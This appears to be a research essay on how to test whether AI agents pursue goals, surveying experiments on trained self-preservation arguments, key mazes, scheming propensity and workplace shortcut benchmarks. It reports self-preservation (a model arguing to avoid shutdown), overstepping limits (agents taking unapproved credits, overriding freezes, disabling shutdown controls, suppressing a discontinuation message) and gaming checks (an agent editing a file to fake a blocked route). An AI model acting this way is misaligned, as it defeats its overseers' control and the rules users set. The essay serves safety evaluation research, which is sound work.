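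A prompt's distance from the training data predicts whether a model will misbehave, but not how. Someone who knew only that a prompt resembled insecure code would expect more insecure code, while someone who thought the model had taken on a malicious character could also expect lies and dangerous advice. But a complete change of character should affect near and distant prompts alike. When Li and colleagues prompted models to play an evil character, harmfulness did not depend on distance, whereas after fine-tuning it did. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned something broad that is more likely to appear when a prompt resembles the training data.

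### Training on reasons to keep running

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, July 2026) examines whether a fine-tuned behavior spreads further when the training examples include a reason for it. In the simplest experiment, a small Qwen model was trained to put its final answers to math problems in a box. Afterward, it boxed only about 10 percent of its answers to other questions. When every training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5 percent. But a neutral sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain the neutral sentence's effect, so the benefit of stating a reason may not come entirely from its meaning.

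They then trained a similar model on 1,362 answers in favor of keeping AI systems running. Larger models wrote three versions of each answer. The first was an argument for continued operation. The second gave the reasons more explicitly and usually in the first person, such as the model losing its shared history with a user. The third left out the model's personal stake but kept the recommendation and many of the practical arguments.

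The test consisted of 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model talked with the trained model for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the conversation for self-preservation from 1 to 10. The version with the most explicit first-person reasons produced the highest scores. In one conversation, which the judge scored 8, the model worked as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available throughout the migration.

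The model may have acquired a goal of staying in operation, which would explain why it kept arguing to stay available when the help-desk user had asked only for an incident note. But similarity to the training data explains the result about as well. The training prompts already covered hypothetical shutdowns and companies' decisions about their AI systems, so the scenarios differed from training more in form than in subject. The model also responded as it had in training, by arguing.

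When training answers include a reason, more situations also count as similar to them. If the stated reason is that a shutdown would destroy shared history, then any situation that threatens shared history resembles the training answers, whatever its other details. With similarity defined this broadly, predictions based on similarity to the training data are the same as predictions based on a goal of staying in operation.

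The scoring makes the comparison harder to interpret. The judge scored self-preserving reasoning as well as actions, and the second version of the answers contained more of that reasoning. A model that merely imitated those answers would therefore score higher than one that imitated the third version, even if both behaviors spread equally far. Comparing how much each model's score fell between the training prompts and the new scenarios would help distinguish wider transfer from stronger training.

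A better test of whether a model has acquired the goal of staying in operation would give it a way to do so other than arguing. If a model fine-tuned only on arguments prevented a shutdown by changing a setting, similarity to its training examples would explain its behavior much less well.

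## Offering useful actions that training never showed

An undemonstrated action is one that a stated part of training neither showed nor rewarded. For a model fine-tuned only on arguments, changing a setting to prevent a shutdown would be an undemonstrated action. Such an action supports goal attribution only if no other part of training taught something like it, so the test's reliability depends on how well the researcher knows what training contained.

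### Four meanings of "never shown"

Researchers who call an action new may be making any of four claims, and each requires them to inspect something different.

| Claim | What a researcher must inspect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning never rewarded the action | Every training environment, and records of what the system did there | Systems stumble on actions that nobody planned |
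| No fine-tuning example shows it | All the fine-tuning data, searched by meaning as well as wording | The same content can appear in other words |
| No pretraining text describes it | The entire pretraining text | Few developers publish it, and it is enormous |
| It is not a recombination of familiar steps | All of the above, plus a rule for what counts as a step | No such rule is generally accepted |

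An action that reinforcement learning never rewarded can still be described in the pretraining data. For example, a model may never have been rewarded for picking a lock, but its pretraining text probably includes instructions for doing it.

The first claim is practical to check for an agent trained in a simulator if the developers kept records of its behavior. Reading the reward function isn't enough, because it usually rewards outcomes, and an agent may reach an outcome in ways its designers did not foresee.

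Checking the second claim requires more than a search for matching words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out that standard checks miss training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They used numerical representations of meaning to search for such items in all of Olmo 3's post-training data. In further experiments, fine-tuning on reworded items at realistic rates could improve a model's results on other items from the same benchmark about as much as fine-tuning on exact copies.

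A tool can also be missing from the training data even though its function is familiar. *Toolcompass* (2026) tests agents on tools that were absent from their later training, but the agents receive a description of each tool, and the new tools may work much like the familiar ones. *AdaReasoner* (2026) gives its model completely different tool definitions at test time but keeps the underlying functions. Both are reasonable tests of whether an agent can adapt to new tools, but they don't show that it can find a new kind of method for reaching a goal.

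Researchers rarely establish the last two claims for large models. Outsiders can't search pretraining text that a developer keeps private. Even when the text is public, they would have to search a vast collection for paraphrases and close analogies, and failing to find any is weak evidence that none exist.

Whether a combination of familiar actions counts as new also depends on what counts as a single action. Every route through a maze consists of moves the agent has made before, so no route is new at the level of individual moves. If "fetch an object" and "open a door" count as single actions, using a fetched key to open a door is new to an agent that has only done the two separately. The researcher has to choose the level before the test. In *SimToolReal* (2026), for example, a simulated robot hand learned to move randomly generated shapes into random positions, then applied what it had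 practiced to real kinds of tools it had never encountered. Its progress with the tools closely followed its progress in training, which the researchers attribute to training having covered the necessary skills.

### Hide-and-seek

Some of the best-known examples of inventive behavior by AI agents fail even the first test. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Touching the boxes or ramps earned no reward.

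After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump into the shelters, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box it was standing on.

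Training can produce the seekers' behavior without any reasoning on their part, although it is natural to say that they wanted to find the hiders and worked out how. An agent whose moves are partly random will occasionally push a ramp against a wall and get over it. If it then sees a hider, the reward makes that sequence of moves slightly more likely next time. By the time ramp use was common enough to count as a strategy, training had rewarded it many times. The agents therefore already had experience with the tricks that were new to the designers.

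Baker and colleagues also trained the agents further on five new tasks. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did better than both comparison groups on three of them. On a task that required building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch and ended up no better, although hiders had built shelters in millions of games. This suggests that the skill was tied to the game, as one would predict from similarity to the training data. But the researchers had reset the last layer of each network before the new training, so the agents could not simply repeat their earlier behavior.

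A better test would be to take a copy of a seeker saved before training had rewarded any use of ramps, freeze its weights, and put it next to a ramp and a shelter. If it used the ramp at once, its training record would do little to explain why.

### A key that opens nothing

An agent might take a new action for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, such as an attraction to anything that looks important. To test for this, experimenters can make the action useless, as in the matched room where the ladder no longer helps. If the agent takes the action equally often whether or not it helps, usefulness does not explain the behavior. The size of any difference shows how much usefulness matters.

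*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control with GPT-OSS 20b. The model saw a text maze, with a character for each square, and chose one move at a time. The researchers told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. In others, the researchers removed the door but left the key. A third set had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them.

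The table compares the results with rough predictions for an agent that aims only to reach the goal and for one that has learned to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues did not make these predictions.

| Maze | If the agent only wants to reach the goal | If it has a habit of collecting keys | Runs in which it took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Always takes the key | Almost always | 100% |
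| There is no door | Takes it only if it is on the way | Usually | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | About half the time | Much more than half | 67.3% |

A simple habit of collecting keys does not easily explain the drop from 100 to 17 percent, but the useless key still influenced the agent. In the mazes without a door, 75 percent of its inefficient moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association.

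The two accounts are compatible if the goal usually prevails when it conflicts with the attraction to the key. When there is no door, fetching the key generally takes extra steps, and the agent seldom did it. When two paths are equally short, fetching the key adds no steps, so even a weak attraction to it can decide which path the agent takes.

The 67.3 percent figure is less informative than it looks because Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the agent took the same path in the matching mazes they ran without the key. If it already preferred that path for some other reason, the key had less effect than a comparison with 50 percent suggests. The agent reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key and 75.5 percent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

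The perfect score with the locked door is also weak evidence that the agent worked out an undemonstrated action for itself, because it had just read in the prompt that a key opens a door and that it must fetch the key first if a door blocks its path. The prompt's emphasis on keys may even have helped attract the agent to them in mazes where they were useless.

Removing the door also changed how the maze looked. A model that had learned "if there is a door, get the key" would take the key in the first kind of maze and mostly leave it in the second, though its behavior wouldn't depend on whether it needed to get through the door. A tighter control would keep the door but put it where it blocks nothing. Gergely and colleagues used an equivalent control with infants, placing the obstacle behind the ball.

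### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also examined what information the model's internal activity contained by training probes, which are small networks that predict a particular fact from another network's activity. One probe was trained to reconstruct the maze from the activity just before the model began to reason about its move. It identified the contents of about 70 percent of squares. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even in 15-by-15 mazes, but it was worse at locating walls.

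The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 82.5 percent of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 percent would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

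This would help goal attribution, which often fails because the observer doesn't know what the system believes. But the real maze predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed one did, with about 87 percent of moves correct when averaged over the maze sizes. The probe probably introduced some of the errors in the map. A slightly wrong map will also make some of the agent's mistakes look correct by chance, so zero is the wrong baseline for the 57.9 percent.

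Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once from the model's activity. It got the next move right 66.5 percent of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 percent using activity from before reasoning and 25 percent for guessing. Activity from before reasoning was more informative about longer plans. Using it, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains a little information about moves several steps ahead.

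A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. In 456 attempts, doing this at a single layer never changed the chosen move. Doing it at every layer did, but that is nearly the same as giving the model the other maze as input. So these experiments haven't identified an internal map or plan that controls what the model does.

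The probes also came from mazes with a single goal and no keys. They can't show whether the model took the key as a means of opening the door. A natural next step would be to run the plan probe on all three kinds of key maze and check whether the plan includes a detour to the key only when there is a door to open.

### Incentives in workplace tests

Tests with more realistic tasks offer the model actions that would serve a goal such as avoiding replacement. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (March 2026), Hopman and colleagues studied scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal its users would not want. They gave agents opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. The agents rarely took these opportunities in realistic conditions, but adding certain instructions that encouraged them to act independently made scheming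 much more common.

The low rates are evidence against predictions that assume current agents strongly want to survive or gain power. They aren't evidence against goal-based predictions in general, since an agent that wants to do its assigned task properly would leave these opportunities alone. An agent that had simply learned to behave well in office settings would leave them alone too.

In one case where scheming was common, removing a single tool reduced the scheming rate from 59 to 3 percent. If the agents needed that tool to scheme, both accounts predict the drop. If they had other ways to scheme, agents with a persistent goal should often have switched to one of them, so the drop suggests a habit tied to that one opportunity. To interpret the result, researchers have to establish which other ways were available and whether the agents could use them.

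*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest study of what influences such behavior. The researchers tested 23 language models in 11 simulated work environments, with more than 600,000 runs. Each environment gave the model a chance to do something its users would not approve of. For example, an assistant that selected messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

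The researchers varied 12 features of these environments independently. Six were strategic features, such as a threat of replacement or human review of the system's work, which should matter to a system that weighs the consequences of its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to consult people when unsure. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behavior.

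The strategic features with the largest effects were whether the model's instructions gave it a goal and whether the people in the scenario had a conflicting goal. Each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10 percent to about 14 percent. When either feature clearly affected a particular model in a particular environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92 percent of the time. Among the non-strategic features, the largest effects came from telling models not to do things people would disapprove of and from telling them how independently to act.

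Overall, the strategic features accounted for about half of the behavior that the 12 features could explain. Järviniemi and colleagues calculated this share by adding the strategic features to the statistical model before the other features, then after them, and averaging the two improvements in its predictions. The share depends on which features they chose to test, so it doesn't mean the AI models were half goal-directed.

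One strategic feature, action efficacy, was close to a usefulness control because it varied whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything. In one environment, an assistant could fail to send an email its user had requested. In the pointless version, the user's calendar showed a meeting with the recipient later that day, so the recipient would get the message anyway. Goal attribution predicts less misbehavior in the pointless version, but the effect was small. An exploratory check also showed no sign that efficacy mattered more when the model had an explicit goal, as it should if the model were choosing actions to achieve that goal.

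Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the behavior. But they don't know whether the models noticed that the action was pointless, since a calendar entry is far less conspicuous than several paragraphs about a conflict. A small effect could therefore mean that the models overlooked the clue. In a different set of tasks, however, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped.

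The evidence for the effects of goals and conflict is also weaker than it first appears. When the researchers left out four environments where the behavior might have been well-intentioned, these effects became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. Much of the original effect came from a scenario about buying computer chips, in which recent Claude models often asked the user to clarify a request instead of carrying it out, a reasonable response to a conflict between colleagues. UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, says it is unclear whether models act against people to serve their own goals or whether a conflict just makes the opportunity easier to notice.

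The way researchers build such tests can also make incentives appear to matter when they don't. In the first versions of these environments, the models usually did nothing wrong, so the researchers had to revise the environments. Suppose a team revises a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. Misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat didn't cause it, because the team tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by revising the environments with randomly chosen models and combinations of features. The same problem arises when researchers add a usefulness control to a scenario after getting the behavior they wanted.

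### The strongest feasible test

None of these experiments combines a fully recorded training history, a new means to a goal, and matched useful and useless versions. The hide-and-seek experiment had a fully recorded training history but lacked the other two. The key mazes had a usefulness control, but the prompt explained the means, and nobody outside OpenAI can search the model's pretraining text. Most of the actions in *Propensity Inference*, such as ignoring a message or dismissing an alert, were familiar.

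An experiment with small agents could meet all three conditions:

1. Train several agents from scratch, with different random seeds, to reach targets in rooms that contain no levers. Record every training episode.
2. In separate episodes with no target and no reward, let the agents discover that pressing a lever lowers a bridge. The agents must be of a kind that learns to predict what will happen next, because one that learns only from reward would have little reason to retain this.
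3. Fix the weights and place one copy of each agent in a room where the target is across a gap and the lever lowers a bridge over it. Place another copy in the same room with the target on the agent's own side. Count only the first attempt in each room.
4. Check separately that the agents can press the lever and have learned what it does, so that a failure to use it is not just a lack of ability or knowledge.

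The agents would learn about the target and the lever separately, as Adams and Dickinson's rats learned separately about pressing and the spoiled food. Training would never reward pressing the lever or show it leading to a target. Walking and pressing would be familiar, but combining them to reach a target would be new at the level the researcher chose beforehand.

Suppose goal attribution gives a probability of 0.7 that an agent presses the lever in a room where it is useful and 0.1 in a room where it is useless. Data-similarity prediction gives 0.1 in both rooms. A third account, on which agents are attracted to levers, gives 0.7 in both. If an agent presses the lever only in the room where it is useful, the probability of this result is 0.63 on the goal account (0.7 × 0.9), 0.09 on the data account and 0.21 on the attraction account. The Bayes factors are therefore 7 for goals over data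 and 3 for goals over attraction. Without the room where the lever is useless, the goal and attraction accounts would have predicted the result equally well. If five separately trained agents all behaved this way, and their results were independent, the factors would be about 17,000 and 243.

Researchers can only partly do this with language models. Open models such as Olmo 3 come with saved copies from different points in training, which can at least show when a behavior appeared. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 16 saved copies of a small Olmo 3 model 76 written scenarios on topics such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior. After the model was fine-tuned on examples, 25.0 percent of its answers showed the kind of reasoning they were looking for. The share rose to 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning, which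 rewarded answers that a program could check, and fell to 11.8 percent by the end, so testing only the finished model would have missed the rise.

The exact rates are uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak. Writing about evading shutdown is also different from doing it, but the same method would work with actions. A researcher could give every saved copy of the model the useful and useless versions of a task, then check whether its behavior began to differ between them before or after it trained on anything similar.

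## Blocking the usual route to the goal

In obstacle insertion, the experimenter closes the route a system normally takes to an outcome, leaves another route open, and watches what happens. Closing the usual route matters because an agent has little reason to try a new action while its old one still works. A system that pursues the outcome should look for the other route, while one that repeats action sequences it learned in training should stall, fail, or keep trying the closed route.

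Tolman and Honzik tested rats this way by blocking paths in mazes. Taking a second route supports attributing a goal to an AI only if training did not already teach it that route, and the same is true of any action that was not demonstrated. For example, an office assistant that emails a file when the upload page is down may have been rewarded for doing that in training.

### Inferred rewards in changed environments

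Two older experiments show what can go wrong with the test. The first is in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where Fu, Luo and Levine tested whether an inferred goal carries over to a changed environment better than a copied policy. They trained an expert on a known reward, then used an algorithm to infer a reward from the expert's behavior alone. Next, they changed the environment and trained a new agent there on the inferred reward. For comparison, they put a policy that imitated the expert into the same changed environment without further training.

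In one task, an agent had to go around the left side of a wall to reach a target, until the researchers moved the wall so that only the right side was open. In another, a simulated four-legged robot had learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The imitating policy scored −58.8 with the disabled robot. A new agent trained on the inferred reward scored 130.3 with a new gait, turning to face forward and crawling on its hind legs. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

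The inferred reward worked only when it depended on the agent's location and not on its actions. When the algorithm could also reward particular actions, it learned to reward whatever the expert had done at each point. In the changed maze, new agents trained on that reward followed the old path into the wall. A reward for going left at the start fits the original behavior as well as a reward for reaching the target, but it describes the expert's habit rather than its goal.

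The comparison with the imitating policy was uneven because only the new agents could learn in the changed environments. Retraining can't fully explain why some of them succeeded, since the agents trained on action-based rewards also trained there and still failed. But every agent that succeeded had first trained in the changed environment, and the only policy tested with fixed weights, the imitating one, failed. The result therefore helps predict what further training would produce in a new environment, but provides little evidence about whether a finished system that pursues a goal would find its own way around an obstacle.

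Later theory limits even that use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behavior, a reward inferred in one environment can be as wrong as possible in another, even if actions have almost the same effects in both. An agent's choices may show how much it values an action overall but not how much it values each possible result. Under other assumptions, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a reward inferred from one expert can transfer if the effects of actions change only slightly, while larger changes require observing at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues reduce the number of demonstrations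 needed by choosing the most informative environments.

### Taxi routes with forced detours

In the second older experiment, the weights stayed fixed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and the network learned to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

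All three networks produced valid routes between new pairs of origins and destinations at least 96 percent of the time. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the networks' turns, at a set probability, with random legal turns that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
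|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Someone who knew only that each network reliably reached its destination would have made the same forecast for all three. The training data predicts the difference between them, because shortest paths never include a taxi that has strayed off course, while random walks consist almost entirely of such cases.

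Vafa and colleagues blamed the failures on incoherent internal maps. When they reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets with physically impossible directions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's location from that activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They also found what they call a goal compass, a pattern of activity that represents the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

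The network mostly failed because its internal record of the taxi's position became wrong. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so a signal for a wrong intersection can override a weak signal for the right one. These errors were most likely when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions make up only 0.1 percent of those in rides like the training rides. In a version of the detour test that forced the network to take its lowest-ranked legal turn three times out of four, strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the success rate from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

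The two networks trained on shortest paths also had a working compass, but poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections in one and 17.1 percent in the other, and the networks succeeded in 0.0 and 0.2 percent of detour tests. A system can therefore steer toward a destination and still fail when something pushes it off its usual route, because it doesn't know the other streets. Failure is evidence against a goal only if the system knew of another route and could have taken it. The best forecast for these networks uses a goal to predict the direction of travel and the training data to predict where the network will get lost.

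### Official routes and shortcuts at work

Language-model agents face similar obstacles when an approved procedure stops working. In the *Instrumental Choices* benchmark, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office tasks on simulated computers, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent had to keep a team's cloud services running when the team's budget ran out. It could scale services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included submitting a job from someone else's account, overriding a maintenance freeze, and disabling the controls that would shut a machine down.

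Each task had eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant. After each run, a program checked the computer's state to see whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had used the shortcut. The researchers report the counts for the baseline and the blocked variant, and the other counts can be calculated from the differences and total they give.

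| Variant | Shortcut | Official route | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | Open | 4 |
| Agent is watched | Forbidden | Open | 6 |
| Vague policy | Unclear | Open | 14 |
| Critical stakes | Forbidden | Open | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential language | Forbidden | Open | 3 |
| Permission given | Permitted and useful | Open | 17 |
| Permission given, no benefit | Permitted but useless | Open | 1 |
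| Official route blocked | Forbidden | Blocked | 37 |

Agents used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Eighteen of those runs came from variants that permitted the shortcut, so the figure is not exactly a rate of rule-breaking. When the rules forbade it and the official route was open, agents used it in 17 of 840 runs, or 2 percent.

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the count from 4 to 37. A later check of the transcripts showed that two of the 37 were false alarms where the agent had only read a file, which hardly changes the comparison. The check supported 83 of the 86 cases overall. In 74 of those, the agent tried the official procedure before turning to the shortcut, and in 78 it explained in ordinary text how the shortcut would help with the task.

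Comparing the two permitted variants tests whether the shortcut's usefulness affects how often it is used. When the shortcut no longer helped, its use fell by 7.6 percentage points, from 17 runs to 1. If usefulness made no difference, each of those 18 uses would be equally likely to occur in either variant, and the chance of finding at most one in the useless variant would be about 1 in 14,000. The evidence is weaker than that, since repeated runs of one model on one task are not independent.

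Raising the stakes had no effect, but this is weak evidence against goals because the official route was open in both high-stakes variants. Agents finished 98.9 percent of tasks across all the variants with an open route. An agent that cares about an outcome should take more risks when more depends on it, but it gains little from a forbidden shortcut if it can succeed legitimately, however important success is. Testing whether agents respond to stakes would require a variant that both raises the stakes and blocks the official route.

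The results also varied greatly between models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3 percent), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9 percent of the cases. So the benchmark does not show that language models generally tend to break rules when it helps them, and a forecast for a particular model has to start from that model's own record.

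Two runs of the blocked budget task show how an observer can attribute the wrong goal. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both scaled services down, requested an extension, and ended up 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance could reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, explaining that transfers needed approval. An observer who assumed the goal was to finish the task would have predicted only GLM-5.1's behavior, while one who assumed it was to finish within the rules would have predicted only GPT-5.5's.

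In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents used the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy reduced this to 4 of 18. So did giving agents an approved way to record the obstacle, which counted as finishing the task. The effect of the approved option is consistent with agents that want to finish and will take a legitimate way to do so. But the reminder worked just as well without giving them a way to finish, so the agents were probably also responding to how prominent the rule was.

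### When looking for another route is itself a habit

Across the variants, agents took shortcuts much more often when they needed them and almost never when the shortcuts were useless. This favors goal attribution over any account in which agents take shortcuts regardless of what the shortcuts achieve. But a forecaster who relies on training data could also have predicted much of this, because developers train agents on hard tasks where the first attempt often fails and reward them for finishing. An agent trained this way may have learned a general routine of reading the documentation when one tool fails and trying another that seems to solve the problem.

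Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, showed that training can strengthen such a routine. They made tools fail in customer-service tasks so that in some episodes retrying the same tool would eventually work, in others the agent had to switch to a different tool, and in the rest nothing would work. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on all three kinds of failure, with notes during training about which tools could replace which. Tested without the notes on 402 new tasks with failing tools, the model's success rate rose from 20.1 to 26.4 percent. It gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a separate set of tool-use problems, so most of what it learned seems specific to tasks like those it trained on. Each figure comes from a single training run.

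The two accounts make nearly the same prediction when the alternative route resembles these trained recoveries. Suppose goal attribution gives a probability of 0.5 that an agent will switch to a familiar backup tool, and data-similarity prediction gives 0.4. A switch then favors goal attribution by a Bayes factor of only 1.25. If the only remaining route is unlike the training data, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.05, and taking that route would favor goal attribution by a Bayes factor of 8.

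Most of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* are familiar in this sense. Moving a balance between accounts, changing a setting and stopping a background program are ordinary steps in computer work, even if the rules forbid them in these tasks. Two blocked runs by Kimi K2.6 come closer to using a new route. In one, the model edited a file so that the system no longer recorded the official route as blocked. In the other, it shut down the support-desk program so that the approved tool would process its notes locally. The automatic scorer marked both runs invalid because they broke the test environment's assumptions, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added them to the count by hand. But nobody has shown that these tricks were absent from the model's training, and two runs are too few to support a conclusion.

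Researchers could run a cleaner experiment using the three kinds of failure in *Bench2Robust*. They would train one copy of a model only on episodes where trying again works, and another only on episodes that require a switch. They would then permanently block one tool and leave a different one available. If the first copy learned a routine of retrying, it should retry more and switch less than before training. If it learned to pursue the completed task, it should switch once retrying has clearly failed. Chen and colleagues mixed all three kinds of episode, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

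### Ability in blocked tasks

An agent that doesn't take the shortcut may be unwilling or unable to. In the blocked variant of *Instrumental Choices*, the agent has to recognize that the official procedure has failed permanently and isn't just slow, find the shortcut, and carry it out. Agents finished only 12 percent of these tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of blocking the route partly depends on whether an agent has the skill to get around the block.

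In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks that could still be solved despite faulty tools. After the first failed call, the models tried the same tool again in 44 to 76 percent of cases and gave up in fewer than 12 percent. Habit would produce this kind of persistence, but trying again was the right response in some of the tasks. In a further test, five models that had failed were told what was wrong with the tools, which raised their success rates on 200 of the tasks by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points. Ten more rounds without this information raised the rates by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. The models had often kept going because they misunderstood the problem, and they could find another way once they understood it.

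A matched test of ability would give agents the same blocked task and tell them to use the shortcut, much as EleutherAI asked models to look for exploits. None of the eight variants does this. The variants that permit the shortcut come closest, but they leave the official route open, so an agent that ignores the shortcut may not need it. If only half of the agents could carry out the shortcut when told to, the 37 uses in 210 blocked runs would mean that about 35 percent of the able agents chose it, instead of 18 percent of all agents. Without such a test, a newer model's greater use of shortcuts might only reflect a better ability to find them.

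## Changing what is rewarded

A reward change test leaves the routes open but changes which outcome is rewarded, as psychologists did when they spoiled a rat's food. A system that pursues reward should change its behavior, while one that repeats what it learned should continue as before. But researchers can change an AI system's reward in at least four ways, and these reveal different things about a system whose weights are fixed.

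| What the researchers change | Can a system with fixed weights notice? | What its response can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reward, followed by retraining | The weights do not stay fixed | What further training would produce |
| A reward signal that the system observes | Yes | Whether it steers by the signal or by what used to earn reward |
| A statement in the prompt about what earns reward | Yes, if it reads and believes the statement | Whether information about scoring affects its choices |
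| The goal in its instructions | Yes | Whether it follows goals that others supply |

Retraining would correct a bad habit too, so researchers learn little about the finished system by changing the reward and retraining. If they change the reward without retraining, most agents can't respond, because they never observe the reward. The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun would have acted the same way whatever the researchers had chosen to reward during the test, so their failure to respond would not have been evidence of habit.

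### Letting an agent see its reward

In 2019 Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment called "reward side-channels", which avoids this problem by making the reward visible to the agent. Researchers would train an agent that observes its reward from the previous step and has a memory, so it can track its total reward. After training, they would change the observed reward so that it no longer matches the original one.

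If the agent has internalized the original objective, it should either keep pursuing it or become confused and do badly on both the old and new objectives. If it has instead learned to pursue whatever the reward signal measures, it should do badly on the old objective and well on the new one. Hubinger suggested comparing this agent with two others, one that never sees its reward and one that sees in advance what reward each available action would bring.

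A switch to the new reward would be hard to interpret, because an agent could make it by following a simple rule. The agent that sees rewards in advance can do well just by picking the action with the largest number. If researchers changed the numbers, it would switch immediately without working out how to achieve anything. An agent that sees only past rewards could manage with a rule almost as simple, such as continuing in the same direction while the number rises and turning when it falls.

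*Reward as Observation* (2026) takes this idea to an extreme. Its policies receive only their most recent rewards and actions, and cannot see their surroundings. Researchers can therefore move a policy unchanged to an environment that looks completely different, as long as the actions and rewards are of the same kind and the reward gives feedback often enough. Such a policy depends on the reward by design, but its behavior could still be a learned reflex, such as turning back as soon as the reward falls. A harder test would require the agent to accept a lower reward for a while to reach a higher one, using a kind of detour that training had not included.

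### Switching the goal in XLand

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested a change of goal in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with a vast number of possible games. An agent sees the world from its own position and receives a goal, but never sees its reward. The goal is made up of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while being near a yellow one.

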